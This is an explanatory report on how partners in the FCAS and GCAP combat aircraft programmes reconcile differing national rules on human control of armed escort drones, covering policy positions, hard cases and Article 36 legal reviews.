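# How partners in joint combat aircraft programmes reconcile different rules on human control of weapons

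## Which combat aircraft are being built jointly, and what is a rule on human control?

In a joint combat aircraft programme, several governments pay for one design, divide the work among their own companies, and each fly the finished aircraft in their own air force. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain built the Eurofighter this way. For the next generation of aircraft, due between 2035 and 2040, France, Germany and Spain started the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), and Britain, Italy and Japan started the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). The fighter part of FCAS ended in June 2026. GCAP is going ahead, and Germany is now considering whether to join it.

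In both programmes, a pilot flies a fighter alongside uncrewed aircraft, a network passes data and tasks between them, and software does some of what the crew of an older aircraft did by hand. This creates a difficulty because each country has its own rules on what a person must decide when its forces use a weapon, and a system that several countries own together has to comply with all of them.

### FCAS and the loss of its fighter

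France and Germany launched FCAS in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. The three wanted it to replace the Eurofighter and France's Rafale from about 2040, at a cost of around €100 billion, according to Großwald's *Germany and France Abandon the Joint FCAS Fighter After Eight Years*, an article from a European defence news service.

Besides the fighter, the plan included escort drones and a network called the combat cloud. *How FCAS Can Move Forward* (Archambault, 2025) describes the drones, which FCAS calls remote carriers, as flying with the crewed aircraft and taking tasks from it. The heavy ones return to base, while the light ones are used only once. The combat cloud would share sensor data, tasks and commands among aircraft and other forces. Its designers wanted it to include satellites, older aircraft such as the Eurofighter, and possibly ships and ground units.

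Seven strands of work, which the partners called pillars, ran side by side. Archambault (2026), in *The Restructuring of FCAS*, lists the companies responsible for each:

| Part of FCAS | Lead | Other main companies |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter | Dassault Aviation (France) | Airbus Germany, Airbus Spain |
| Engine | Safran (France) for design, MTU Aero (Germany) for servicing | ITP Aero (Spain) |
| Escort drones | Airbus Germany | MBDA (light drones), Satnus (Spain) |
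| Combat cloud | Airbus Germany | Thales (France), Indra (Spain) |
| Sensors | Indra (Spain) | Thales (France), the FCMS consortium (Germany) |
| Simulation | no single lead named | Dassault, Airbus Germany, Indra |
| Stealth | no single lead named | Dassault, Airbus Germany, Airbus Spain |

Dassault and Airbus never fully agreed on what they were building. Dassault saw the fighter as the main part of FCAS and the other parts as ways to improve it. Airbus presented FCAS as a system for managing a battle, not necessarily centred on a fighter.

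Dassault and Airbus also quarrelled over who was in charge. Dassault led the fighter, but Airbus held the German and Spanish shares, which made up two thirds of the work, and Dassault complained that its partners could outvote it. Dassault wanted to choose the subcontractors and divide the work itself. It denies press reports from 2025 that it asked for 80 per cent of the work. Airbus told Tran (2026, *From Fighter to Cloud*) that it accepted Dassault as prime contractor but wanted "interdependency", whereas Dassault wanted Airbus to be a subcontractor.

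Politicians had already forced a compromise in 2022 so that the technology phase could begin. RUSI's *FCAS*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, recounts that the next phase, in which the companies would build a prototype, was due in 2025, but neither company submitted the required bid. A joint statement promised for Christmas 2025 never came. Another attempt in April 2026 failed. On 5 June Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron decided to stop, and they announced the decision on 8 June.

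A disagreement over military requirements underlay the industrial quarrel. France needs a fighter that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, because the Rafale does both. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026) explains that Germany mainly wanted a conventionally armed aircraft with no carrier role. French experts reply that everyone knew of the nuclear and carrier requirements in 2017, and that these were France's own additions, outside the shared design. But as late as September 2025, Éric Trappier, who runs Dassault, told a French parliamentary commission that the partners had not agreed even on the size of the aircraft. Archambault concludes that the companies failed to execute largely because the governments had failed to decide, and the aircraft's size, at least, was probably for the governments to settle.

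None of these explanations involves human control of weapons, so the end of the FCAS fighter is not evidence that countries with different rules on autonomy cannot build an aircraft together. The project collapsed before anyone had to make those rules fit a finished design.

Sources disagree on how much of the rest will survive. Jennings (2026), in *ILA 2026*, reported in June that joint work on the other six parts would continue. Three weeks later, Archambault called talk of continuation "illusory" because the prototype phase could not start without a fighter to build towards. The existing contracts had therefore expired or soon would, Archambault wrote, and any further work would need new objectives and perhaps new teams. Before the split, RUSI's commentary had also expressed doubt that joint work on the engine, the drones and the software would outlast it.

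The two governments' statements since then look more like a fresh start than a continuation of old contracts. Merz told the Berlin air show on 10 June that the combat cloud should become a central Franco-German defence project, covering land, sea and space as well as air. In July the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) agreed to define a "European collaborative combat standard", a framework of shared interfaces that would let European fighters and escort drones work together, whoever builds them. Such a standard involves much less than building a joint aircraft, but it would still let aircraft from countries with different rules pass information, and perhaps tasks, to each other.

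France is still developing a fighter. Its defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, told parliament that almost all of the €2.5 billion invested so far would serve continued work on a jet, according to AFP's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040* (2026). The 2027 budget sets aside €2.74 billion for a phase that should lead to a flying prototype, either as a national project or in some new framework, according to Großwald's *France Moves the SCAF Fighter to a New Format* (2026). SCAF is the French abbreviation for FCAS.

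### GCAP, and Germany's search for a partner

Britain, Italy and Japan have worked together on GCAP since December 2022 and plan first deliveries in 2035. The programme centres on a crewed fighter, which here too the designers intend to operate with uncrewed aircraft. Preller (2026), in *What Europe's Fighter Jet Programmes reveal about Defence Coordination*, credited the three countries' treaty with steadying the project, but warned in April that its future depended on British funding beyond June.

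While Britain's defence investment plan was late, the partners funded the companies through a £686 million stop-gap contract that ran out on 30 June 2026. Britain published the plan that day, with £8.6 billion for GCAP over four years; observers had expected about £6 billion. Three days later, the partners' joint agency signed a contract worth £4.6 billion, as Kington (2026) reports in *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*. The contract went to Edgewing, the consortium of BAE Systems (Britain), Leonardo (Italy) and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement. It pays for eighteen months of work to finish the concept and assessment phase and carry out further detailed design. The three countries will therefore be settling the aircraft's design until about the end of 2027.

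Other countries would like to take part in GCAP. Canada became the programme's first observer in July (Dominguez, 2026, *Canada becomes first observer to British-Italian-Japanese GCAP fighter project*). This gives it a close view of the project without making it a partner. Germany's case is harder because its large aircraft industry expects work.

On 8 October the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, raised German participation in GCAP with Merz in Berlin. The German government agreed to explore the idea but called this "neither a decision nor a pre-decision" (Großwald, *Burnham Offers Germany a Route Into GCAP With Italy and Japan*, 2026). Later that month Merz visited Japan and said the three partners had already gone far in dividing up the industrial work. Japan hopes for an answer by the start of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Merz Weighs German Role in Japan, Italy and Britain's GCAP Project*,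 2026). The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, met his British counterpart on 2 November and announced talks with Italy and Japan in the following weeks (Marin, *Germania discută cu Italia şi Japonia*, 2026). Within days he said he wanted a decision in principle by the end of March 2027.

Pistorius described two options, according to Knauth (2026) in *Pistorius will bis März Entscheidung über Kampfjet-Kooperation*. Germany could join GCAP, provided its entry did not cause a delay that its members would find unacceptable, or Airbus could develop an aircraft with other European partners for the early 2040s.

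Sweden and Spain are the most likely partners for that alternative. An internal German defence ministry paper, reported by *Politico* in October, described a partnership with them as "more advantageous and more promising" than GCAP because the three countries have similar military requirements and start from comparable positions. Linnemann (2026) cautions in *Schweden oder Briten* that the paper is not government policy and that someone may have leaked it to strengthen Germany's hand against the GCAP members. Linnemann adds that Sweden has made no firm commitment and is at an earlier stage of planning. Germany would have to start again on government structures, industrial partners and development work, with no guarantee that Airbus and Saab would get on better than Airbus and Dassault did.

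The GCAP members have also not agreed on how Germany should join. On 14 November the *Financial Times* reported that Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, had opposed equal partnership for Germany and proposed observer status instead. The ministry called this account "entirely misleading". It confirmed that it had proposed an observer role, but as a first stage that would let Germany receive information at once and become a full member sooner (D'Urso, 2026, *Italy Backs Germany's GCAP Full Membership Ambitions*). If Germany spent 2027 as an observer, the three members might settle much of the design before it had a formal say.

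That prospect also worries people in Germany. *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP* (Satam, 30 November 2026) reported that the works council at Airbus's military aircraft site in Manching had rejected GCAP and called for a national project that foreign partners could join later. Volker Mayer-Lay, who follows the air force for parliament and belongs to Merz's party, prefers Spain and Sweden as partners, perhaps with Canada. At the beginning of December 2026, the German government had not yet chosen.

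RUSI's commentary had predicted part of the trouble. It said German industry would be unlikely to accept less than an equal share and real influence over the technical requirements, and that reopening the existing agreements could threaten the whole programme. A country would have to state in those requirements what the aircraft may do without human involvement.

### What a rule on human control governs

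A human control rule is any national rule on what a person must decide, supervise or be able to stop when a weapon is used. It may appear in a law, a policy paper or an order for one operation. Germany is among the states that favour "meaningful human control", the standard that people keep real control over decisions to use lethal force. Britain asks for "context-appropriate human involvement", which lets the human role vary with the system and the situation. Most of what software does on a combat aircraft, such as moving the tail surfaces, falls outside these rules.

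The rules apply during an attack. Suppose a fighter with two armed escort drones is sent to destroy a mobile missile launcher. American doctrine divides such an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and allied air forces use much the same list.

In the *find* step, a drone's receivers pick up a radar signal among many others, and software flags it. People usually take no part because they could not sort the signals fast enough. This still affects later decisions, since a pilot can judge only what the software displays.

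In the *fix* step, the aircraft work out where the signal comes from and what is sending it. Software compares the signal and the camera image with a library of known equipment and suggests an identification. The pilot may have to confirm it, or may only watch as the system adds the launcher to a list.

In the *track* step, the launcher drives off and a drone follows it, with a person supervising at most. Most governments could leave this task to a machine without much argument, as long as the drone does not go on to attack.

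The *target* step is the decision whether to attack, and how. It involves judging whether the object is really a launcher and not a lorry of similar shape, who lives in the houses beside the road, whether the expected harm to them would be excessive, and whether the orders permit an attack in this area. Software can readily choose which drone should fire and with what weapon. The other questions call for a judgement about law and circumstances, which in crewed operations normally falls to the pilot or to a commander on the ground, who may have a legal adviser at hand.

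At the *engage* stage, the drone releases its weapon. A person may give the command, have a few seconds to forbid it, or play no part. Some missiles can still be ordered to turn away in flight, but with the others no one can change the outcome after release.

In the *assess* step, sensors examine the damage and software reports a hit or a miss. If the software reports that the launcher survived and the system fires again without asking the pilot, the pilot's single approval has covered two attacks, and a bus may have stopped on the road before the second.

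Three phrases describe the human role. With a person *in the loop*, the machine waits for someone to decide on the action. With a person *on the loop*, the machine acts while someone watches and can intervene. With people *out of the loop*, no one can intervene once the machine has started.

The phrases apply to individual steps in an attack rather than to a whole aircraft. In the example, the same drone may search with people out of the loop, follow the launcher with the pilot on the loop, and need the pilot in the loop before it fires. A government that promises to keep "a human in the loop" has therefore promised little unless it says which action it means. Two air forces might also mean different things by the pilot's decision, though both would say the pilot had decided. One might require approval for each launcher, while the other might let the pilot approve, in advance, attacks on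 any launcher of a certain type inside a marked area for the next twenty minutes.

Supervision is even more fragile. A pilot who has three seconds to stop a drone's attack while flying under fire is nominally on the loop but may be unable to intervene. Supervision also depends on a radio link. If an enemy jams it, the pilot can no longer stop the drone from attacking, unless the designers have made it hold its fire whenever it loses contact.

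### Four places where a country can fix its rule

What should happen when the link fails is a good example of a choice that a country can make in more than one place.

A government can build its rule on human control into the drone's design. Engineers can make the weapon stay locked until a person sends a coded signal, and can give the drone a link good enough to send that person a usable picture. These decisions come years before the first flight. They are hard to bypass under the pressure of an operation, and expensive to alter if the government changes its mind.

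A rule on human control can be applied through the drone's software settings. Before take-off, specialists choose from the options the design allows. They set which types of target the drone may propose and in which areas, whether it needs approval for each attack, and whether it turns for home when it loses contact. Two otherwise identical drones may therefore behave quite differently.

A partner can rely on mission orders. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when, where and how they may use force, might forbid drone attacks within a given distance of a town or require a senior commander's approval. A headquarters can change them overnight. But they are addressed to people, so they affect what the drone does only if a person applies them in flight or someone has translated them into settings beforehand.

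A country can instead apply its rule at the moment of weapon release, for example by requiring the pilot to look at a live picture of the target before giving the command. The pilot can then consider facts about the particular case that no engineer could have known. But the pilot may be tired or rushed, and the display may leave something out.

Orders can forbid something that the design permits, but they cannot make an aircraft do something its design does not allow. If a drone cannot send a picture, an order to look at the picture before firing can only keep the drone from firing. A drone with a weapon lock that always needs a human signal will not fire without one, however permissive its owner's orders are.

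A country that builds its own aircraft controls all four places and can make up in one for what it has left open in another. For example, it might accept a permissive design because it trusts its own settings and orders. Partners in a shared aircraft cannot count on this because they have to agree on the design together, perhaps before some of them have decided what their rule on escort drones will be. A partner that joins late, as Germany would in GCAP, finds that part of the design has already been chosen. Building the aircraft to the most cautious partner's rule may deny the others something they consider lawful and useful, while building it to the most permissive rule leaves the cautious partner to rely on settings and orders alone.

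Each country could apply its own rule on human control by loading its own settings, but only if it can inspect and change them and test what the aircraft then does. Whether it can do so depends on who holds the code. Orders remain national, but the combat cloud is meant to let aircraft of several countries pass tasks to one another, so a pilot under one country's orders may pass a task to a drone under another's.

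The difference in rules has practical consequences when a weapon is released. Suppose an Italian pilot approves an attack and the nearest armed drone is British. A person has made the decision, but before takeoff the two governments would need to have settled whether that pilot was the right person to make it and would have the information that British rules require.

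## How far do the partner countries' rules on autonomy differ?

All six partner governments have declared that they will not use lethal weapons that operate entirely outside human control. They differ over the much larger group of weapons that stay under human command but carry out parts of an attack on their own, which would include an armed escort drone. On some practical points, opinion is as divided within one country as it is between countries.

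These positions appear in documents that are not equally binding. A law binds the government, and only parliament can change it. A ministry directive binds officials and the armed forces, but a minister can rewrite it. A country uses a diplomatic statement to tell other governments what it intends. Going back on it is embarrassing, but the statement does not bind engineers or pilots. Most of what the six governments have published on autonomy is policy papers, directives and diplomatic statements.

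The law that binds the partner countries on autonomous weapons is general and older than the technology. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, and must take precautions. No treaty prohibits autonomous weapons as such, according to *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), by the French senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc. The European Union's AI Act, which would otherwise apply in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, excludes military uses, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), a commentary from a research centre at the American military academy at West Point.

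### France

France's armed forces minister, Florence Parly, renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2019. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) sets out the French position in more detail. The committee advises the minister and its opinions are not binding, but Le Gleut and colleagues treat this one as a refinement of French doctrine.

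The Defence Ethics Committee calls a weapon fully autonomous only if its software can change the weapon's operating rules, particularly those on engaging targets, and so go beyond the framework set for the mission. The weapon must also be able to act without any commander having assessed the situation. France had given up fully autonomous weapons, but the committee noted that French doctrine and diplomacy used the term for systems that did not yet exist.

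The committee accepts partially autonomous weapons under certain conditions. After assessing the situation, a commander may let the weapon identify, classify, intercept and engage targets within limits of time and space. The commander must define the target, area, duration, constraints and rules of engagement for every mission. The weapon must be unable to leave that framework unless the chain of command intervenes, and only the chain of command may cancel a mission or change its targets. One weapon may not give another a task that departs from the original framework until a commander has approved it. That condition would apply directly to drones that share tasks over a combat cloud.

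The committee admitted that a commander might, in exceptional cases, find it useful to let a weapon operate outside its framework. It concluded that correct use alone was not enough to distinguish acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, and that engineers and commanders also needed safeguards in the weapon's design and in the organisation around it.

The committee also argued that using fully autonomous weapons would violate the French constitution, because it would break the chain of command and limit the government's freedom to direct its forces. If the committee is right, no minister could lift the ban. But the committee is only an advisory body, and its reading of the constitution is much weaker than a statute or a court judgment. Another opinion on military AI, available on the French government information site Vie publique, makes the more modest legal claim that AI used in operations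 falls under the same law as other weapons: the conventions France has accepted, its constitution, and its laws and decrees.

Two French parliamentary reports, written three weeks apart in 2026, disagree on whether a person must approve each attack. The deputy Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (N° 2748)*, writes that France can accept partially autonomous weapons if a human still makes the final decision to engage. Senator Le Gleut and colleagues instead put the operator on the loop, with limits set beforehand. The wording of the 2021 opinion is closer to the senators' position, since it includes engagement among the tasks that a commander may hand over. An air force that followed Pribetich would need different displays and training, and a more reliable radio link, than one that followed the senators.

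Pribetich also doubts the French distinction would survive a war. Once a government sets a threshold, manufacturers can build weapons that stay just below it and are easy to switch to greater autonomy. The resolution he presented calls for a clear doctrine on autonomy in weapons, which implies he does not think France has one.

### Germany

German officials start from the principle that people must make decisions over life and death. The Bundeswehr (2026), Germany's armed forces, words this more loosely on its website, saying that under its AI strategy people will continue to make the important decisions and AI will support them. At the United Nations, German diplomats add that the degree of control required depends on the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. According to the Lieber Institute commentary, they also count the control people exercise while designing a weapon as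 human control.

In June 2021 Germany and France proposed a common approach to other governments. The minutes of the FCAS Forum (2021), a discussion group on the responsible use of technology in FCAS, summarise their paper. Under the proposal, states would promise not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use lethal weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command. They could have other weapons with autonomous functions, provided people remained responsible and kept "appropriate/sufficient human control". Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. The proposal does not give German forces any instructions.

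The defence ministry's own guidelines on AI come closer to doing so. The ministry had worked on them for years before they became available in May 2026, according to Table.Briefings' *AI guidelines* (2026). Earlier that month, the Lieber Institute commentary said that Bundeswehr guidelines explicitly reject fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate outside meaningful human oversight.

In September, however, *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026) reported that the German government considers it possible in principle to use weapons without human action, and that it is pressing for more leeway abroad. This may be a retreat from the rule that people decide over life and death, but the two positions could also be compatible. If a commander decides what a weapon may attack, where and for how long, a person has made a decision even though nobody acts at the moment of release. Germany's position would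 then be close to that of the French senators, though its government would still have to explain how specific the commander's decision must be.

The legal scholar Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, finds the same gap in the international debate, which revolves around human control although governments have yet to define the term precisely. The German parliament's research service has tried to give it some content. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a study completed on 6 November, it examines control under five headings:

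- whether the person has information about the system and understands it;
- whether the system behaves predictably;
- whether the person can monitor it and step in;
- whether stepping in would still have an effect;
- whether someone can be held responsible.

The study is a commissioned paper for one member of parliament and does not represent parliament's view. Press coverage presented it as a warning about the attack drones that the Bundeswehr had just begun to test. Wiegold (2026) disagreed in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, writing that the study deals with autonomous weapons in general and that, under its analysis, the German drones seem to raise comparatively few legal problems.

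### Britain

Britain opposes weapons that would operate without context-appropriate human involvement. It has told the United Nations that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The Lieber Institute commentary explains that Britain uses this term for weapons that operate without such involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. The definition is somewhat circular, because what it rules out depends on how much human involvement the government thinks each context requires.

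The British Ministry of Defence set out its position in June 2022 in its AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which is a political commitment without statutory force. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the policy accepts either real-time supervision by a person or control through limits that people set on the weapon's operation beforehand. The second form matters a great deal for an escort drone because it does not depend on a radio link.

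Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, a directive the ministry issued in November 2024, sets out how officials and the armed forces are to put the 2022 policy into practice, including how to assess the risks of an AI system and who is accountable for them. It is therefore a more practical constraint on someone buying or testing software for a British aircraft than anything British diplomats have told the United Nations.

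### Italy, Spain and Japan

There is less evidence on Italy and Spain, and most of it concerns their diplomatic positions. Le Gleut and colleagues list Italy, Spain and Germany among the countries that share France's position on fully autonomous weapons. Pribetich lists Spain as a supporter of a legally binding agreement to preserve human control over lethal force.

In October 2021 the FCAS Forum heard that Spain was holding discussions on responsible AI in defence but had not yet formalised them, and was especially interested in building ethics into target recognition. Spain's defence ministry adopted an AI strategy in 2023, but it is not a law. Italy has a general law on AI, Law 132 of September 2025, but it exempts the armed forces' defence activities. An Italian or Spanish pilot could not tell from these positions whether each target needs separate approval.

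Japan's main document is a June 2025 defence ministry guideline on the research and development of equipment that uses AI, an administrative rule for the ministry's own projects. Officials sort equipment by risk, according to how far AI affects its destructive capability. They then check whether high-risk projects would comply with international law and keep people involved. The ministry will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons.

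The guideline covers the design stage, which GCAP is still in. If the Japanese ministry applies the guideline to GCAP, its officials will have to ask, before the design is final, what a person does in an attack. Britain and Italy would then need an answer that satisfies Japan, even if their own rules would let them leave the person's role to software settings.

### Meaningful control and context-appropriate involvement

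Under the standard of meaningful human control, a person who presses a button controls an attack only if they understand the target and have time to refuse. Under context-appropriate human involvement, a government first considers what the weapon is, where it will operate and what could go wrong, and then decides what people should do.

The standards of meaningful human control and context-appropriate human involvement overlap more than their supporters imply. Germany accepts that the required control varies with the context. According to the Lieber Institute commentary, Britain accepts that context-appropriate involvement must result in meaningful human control, enough to satisfy its policies, its ethical principles and the law of armed conflict. At the UN talks in early 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit weapons that allowed for neither "meaningful human control" nor context-appropriate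 human judgement and control, according to the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will.

Le Gleut and colleagues report that France has campaigned with Germany for binding rules, but prefers the term "appropriate" control to "meaningful" control because it finds "appropriate" easier to apply. Its wording is therefore closer to Britain's.

The standards still differ in how they would treat a bad case, such as that of the pilot with three seconds to stop a drone's attack. Under the test of meaningful control, the supervision would fail if the pilot could not understand the situation and act in that time. A British official could reply that in fast air combat the appropriate involvement came earlier, when people chose the area and the type of target. But a German official might say much the same, since Germany counts control in design as well as in use. A country's choice of phrase therefore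 does little to predict whether it would allow the attack.

More concrete criteria would be more useful to engineers. Pribetich suggests looking at how much information and time the operator has, whether the operator can really interrupt or alter the action, and how predictable the system is. This list largely matches the headings that the German parliament's research service chose, although it comes from a country that prefers a different phrase. Partners could turn such criteria into design requirements, such as the picture a drone must send, the seconds a pilot must have, and a command that reliably aborts the attack, though they would still have to agree on the numbers.

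### Treaty or no treaty

The partners disagree most openly about whether new international law is needed. The main forum for this debate is the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that allows states to ban or restrict particular types of weapon. It works by consensus, so a few governments can block a decision. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others blocked progress towards binding rules on autonomous weapons in December 2021.

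In September 2025 France, Germany and 37 other states declared that a draft text was good enough to begin negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign for a treaty, puts the total at 42 states. According to the Lieber Institute commentary, Britain did not join the statement because it believes existing law and national measures suffice.

Only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed its 20 non-binding principles, and the United States and China were not among them, Dawn reported. The principles affirm human responsibility for weapons that use AI, encourage clear chains of command, and call for governments to share information about national oversight where security allows. A country could sign them and still choose any of the positions described above on approving individual targets, so a signature reveals little about what its drones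 are allowed to do.

Hopes for a treaty then rested on the convention's review conference in November 2026. The expert group preparing for the conference had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, including elements of a possible agreement. But according to a United Nations transcript, the group had worked on the agreement "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding.

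CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments at the UN conference agreed to keep talking, after opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers had weakened the outcome. They gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to the headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The UN is therefore unlikely to give the GCAP partners a common binding rule before they finish the current round of design.

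Governments that disagree about a treaty do not necessarily disagree about how much autonomy to give their drones. One may want a treaty that bans only weapons outside any chain of command, and still give its own drones considerable freedom. Another may oppose a treaty but order its forces to get human approval for every shot.

### Three hard cases

The table below shows how the published positions would apply to three situations that an escort drone or its fighter could face. Where no document addresses a situation directly, the answer is an inference from general principles.

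| Country | The link fails after a person has approved the target | The drone picks among radars in an approved area | The aircraft defends itself automatically against missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Possible within the commander's limits, with safeguards for a lost link | Yes for Le Gleut and colleagues; no for Pribetich | Yes, within preset limits |
| Germany | Unclear: a person chose the target but can no longer stop the attack | Unclear: approving an area may or may not count as deciding | Probably yes |
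| Britain | Possible if the limits set beforehand suit the situation | Possible on the same condition | Probably yes |
| Italy and Spain | Open; both reject only full autonomy | Open, for the same reason | Probably yes |
| Japan | Open; people must be involved in some form | Open, for the same reason | Probably yes |

Suppose a pilot approves a drone strike on a missile launcher, and jamming cuts the link two minutes before the drone is due to fire. A person has chosen the target, so the drone is not selecting it. But if a bus then stops beside the launcher, nobody can call off the attack.

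The Defence Ethics Committee came closest to dealing with this. Where people need to be able to take control of a weapon, it suggested means such as constant communication, a device that aborts the manoeuvre or sends the weapon home, and self-destruction if the link fails, which designers should adapt to the weapon's speed and surroundings. These are examples to choose from, so a French drone that lost its link would not always have to abandon its attack. But it would have to stay inside its framework. If the launcher drove out of the approved area, the drone could not follow, because only the chain of command, which it could no longer reach, could approve a new framework.

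Existing missiles offer a precedent for letting a drone continue an attack without further human action. Le Gleut and colleagues point out that "fire-and-forget" missiles pursue a target on their own after launch, and that nobody classes them as fully autonomous weapons. The comparison works well for a drone that is seconds from releasing its weapon, but it weakens as the delay grows. If the drone can wait half an hour, the situation on the ground has much more time to change. A sensible rule would therefore set a maximum interval between approval and attack, but the French opinion leaves that interval to the commander.

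The Deutscher Bundestag study covers weapons without a continuous data link separately. A drone that loses its link may still satisfy some of the study's general headings, because the pilot understands it, its behaviour is predictable and it is clear who is responsible. But the pilot can no longer monitor the drone or step in. Whether Germany would allow the attack depends on whether it treats the headings as factors to weigh or as conditions that a weapon must meet in full. Britain could allow it more easily because its 2022 policy recognises limits set beforehand as a form of control, but it would still have to judge whether those limits were adequate for a road with civilian traffic.

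People disagree more sharply about the radar case. A commander approves attacks on air-defence radars of a certain type, in one valley, for forty minutes. The drone finds four of them and attacks two, both with crews, without anyone having chosen those two individually.

The drone may be acceptable, conditionally acceptable or forbidden, depending on which French text is applied. The French senators could consider it properly supervised, with a human on the loop, as long as someone watches it and can stop it. Pribetich's version of the French rule would require a person to approve each of the two attacks. Under an older French definition, the drone would be a lethal autonomous weapon. In 2020 two members of the National Assembly, Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde, applied that term to any weapon that chooses and engages a target without human intervention in a changing environment. The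 Defence Ethics Committee recorded their definition before adopting a narrower one.

Germany faces the same choice, worded differently. If approving the valley counts as a decision over life and death, the attack can go ahead. If each crew's fate requires its own decision, the drone needs two approvals. Britain could again rely on the limits set in advance, but they would have to cover more here than in the case of the lost link. Software can recognise a known type of radar from its signal fairly well, but judging whether a family is sheltering in the building next to it is much harder. The commander would have to rule out that danger for the entire valley before the drone arrived, which is more plausible in a desert than on the edge of a town.

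The stricter reading also has a practical drawback. Jamming is often heaviest around air defences, so the drone may lose its link just when it needs approval to attack the second radar. Without that approval, the drone would have to hold its fire, and the crewed aircraft behind it would face a radar that another partner's drone might already have destroyed.

Automatic defence against incoming missiles causes the least disagreement. Warships already carry such systems, including the American Phalanx gun, which detects, classifies and engages threats without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The Defence Ethics Committee cites it as a weapon that works within a limited, predetermined framework. Pribetich, who is warier of autonomy than the senators, acknowledges that air defences have long had highly automated modes because reaction times are short. A missile has nobody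 aboard, so destroying it is not in itself a decision about anyone's life. Le Gleut and colleagues extend this reasoning to fights between drones and want France to develop more autonomous systems for defence.

Partners that agree on the principle still face the risk of mistakes. The Defence Ethics Committee considered what would happen if an automatic system destroyed a non-hostile aircraft. Investigators would have to establish who chose to use the system in those surroundings, whether that person knew it could make such an error, and whether its designers had documented the risk. On a jointly built fighter, the designers and the person who chose to use the system might come from different countries.

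The partners would also need to define defence narrowly. Releasing decoys or shooting down an incoming missile raises few objections under any of the six positions. But if the fighter automatically fired back at the aircraft or ground battery that launched the missile, it would be attacking the people who operate that aircraft or battery. The partners would then face the same disagreement as over the radars, and anyone trying to intervene would have only seconds to do so.

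## Who decides whether a jointly built weapon is lawful?

Each country decides for itself, even when several have designed and paid for the weapon together. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires every state that has joined the treaty to determine whether international law would prohibit its use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. This legal review also covers "means" of warfare, such as sensors and software that help forces to attack, and "methods", such as sending drones in swarms.

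The duty binds all six partner governments. France, Germany, Italy and Spain have joined the protocol, as has every other EU member (Boulanin, Goussac and colleagues, *Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Britain ratified it in 1998 and Japan acceded in 2004. The United States is not a party. It reviews its weapons as a matter of policy but does not accept that Article 36 has become customary law, which would also bind states outside the treaty (Buchan, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, 2026).

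A programme office therefore cannot clear a weapon for all the partners. GCAP's joint agency can sign contracts and collect test results, but it is not a party to the protocol. One partner also cannot rely on another's review. Buchan writes that a state acquiring a weapon has to reach its own conclusion, because a seller's claims about accuracy may not hold up in practice and because the buyer may combine the weapon with equipment or tactics that nobody else considered. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) adds that Britain reviews equipment an ally has already reviewed and put into service, because states have different legal obligations and may interpret shared ones differently.

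The partners' legal obligations differ in places. Article 36 requires each state to check a weapon against every rule of international law that applies to that state. The five European partners are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, but Japan is not. A drone that films a whole town for days in search of a launcher might therefore raise a privacy question for a European reviewer that does not arise in the same form for a Japanese one.

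A legal review also covers less than a government's decision to use a weapon. It does not settle whether the weapon is ethical or good value, or whether it fits a national policy that is stricter than the law. For example, a partner's lawyers could find an armed escort drone lawful, and its ministers could still refuse to arm it.

### When the duty begins

The duty to review whether a new weapon is lawful applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. Buchan reads "study" to include paying a company to research a weapon. On that reading, Britain, Italy and Japan must already review any weapons and targeting systems they are paying Edgewing to work on. Considering a purchase also counts as study, so Germany may have the duty while it is still deciding whether to join.

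A review at the study stage can be brief, because there is little to examine. Reviews become more intensive during development, when engineers have something to test. The state must review the weapon again before it enters service, though this can be quicker if the earlier reviews went well.

For a jointly built aircraft, the early reviews matter most. If a Japanese lawyer objects in 2027 that the drone's images are too poor for anyone to recognise a civilian vehicle, the engineers can specify a better camera or a faster link. If the same objection comes in 2034, Japan might have to choose between making an expensive modification and using the drone only over the sea.

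### How the partners carry out reviews

Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure for reviewing new weapons. More than 170 countries are bound to carry out reviews, but Buchan says fewer than twenty are known to do so. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) includes questionnaire answers in which Britain, Germany and other countries describe their procedures, though details may have changed since.

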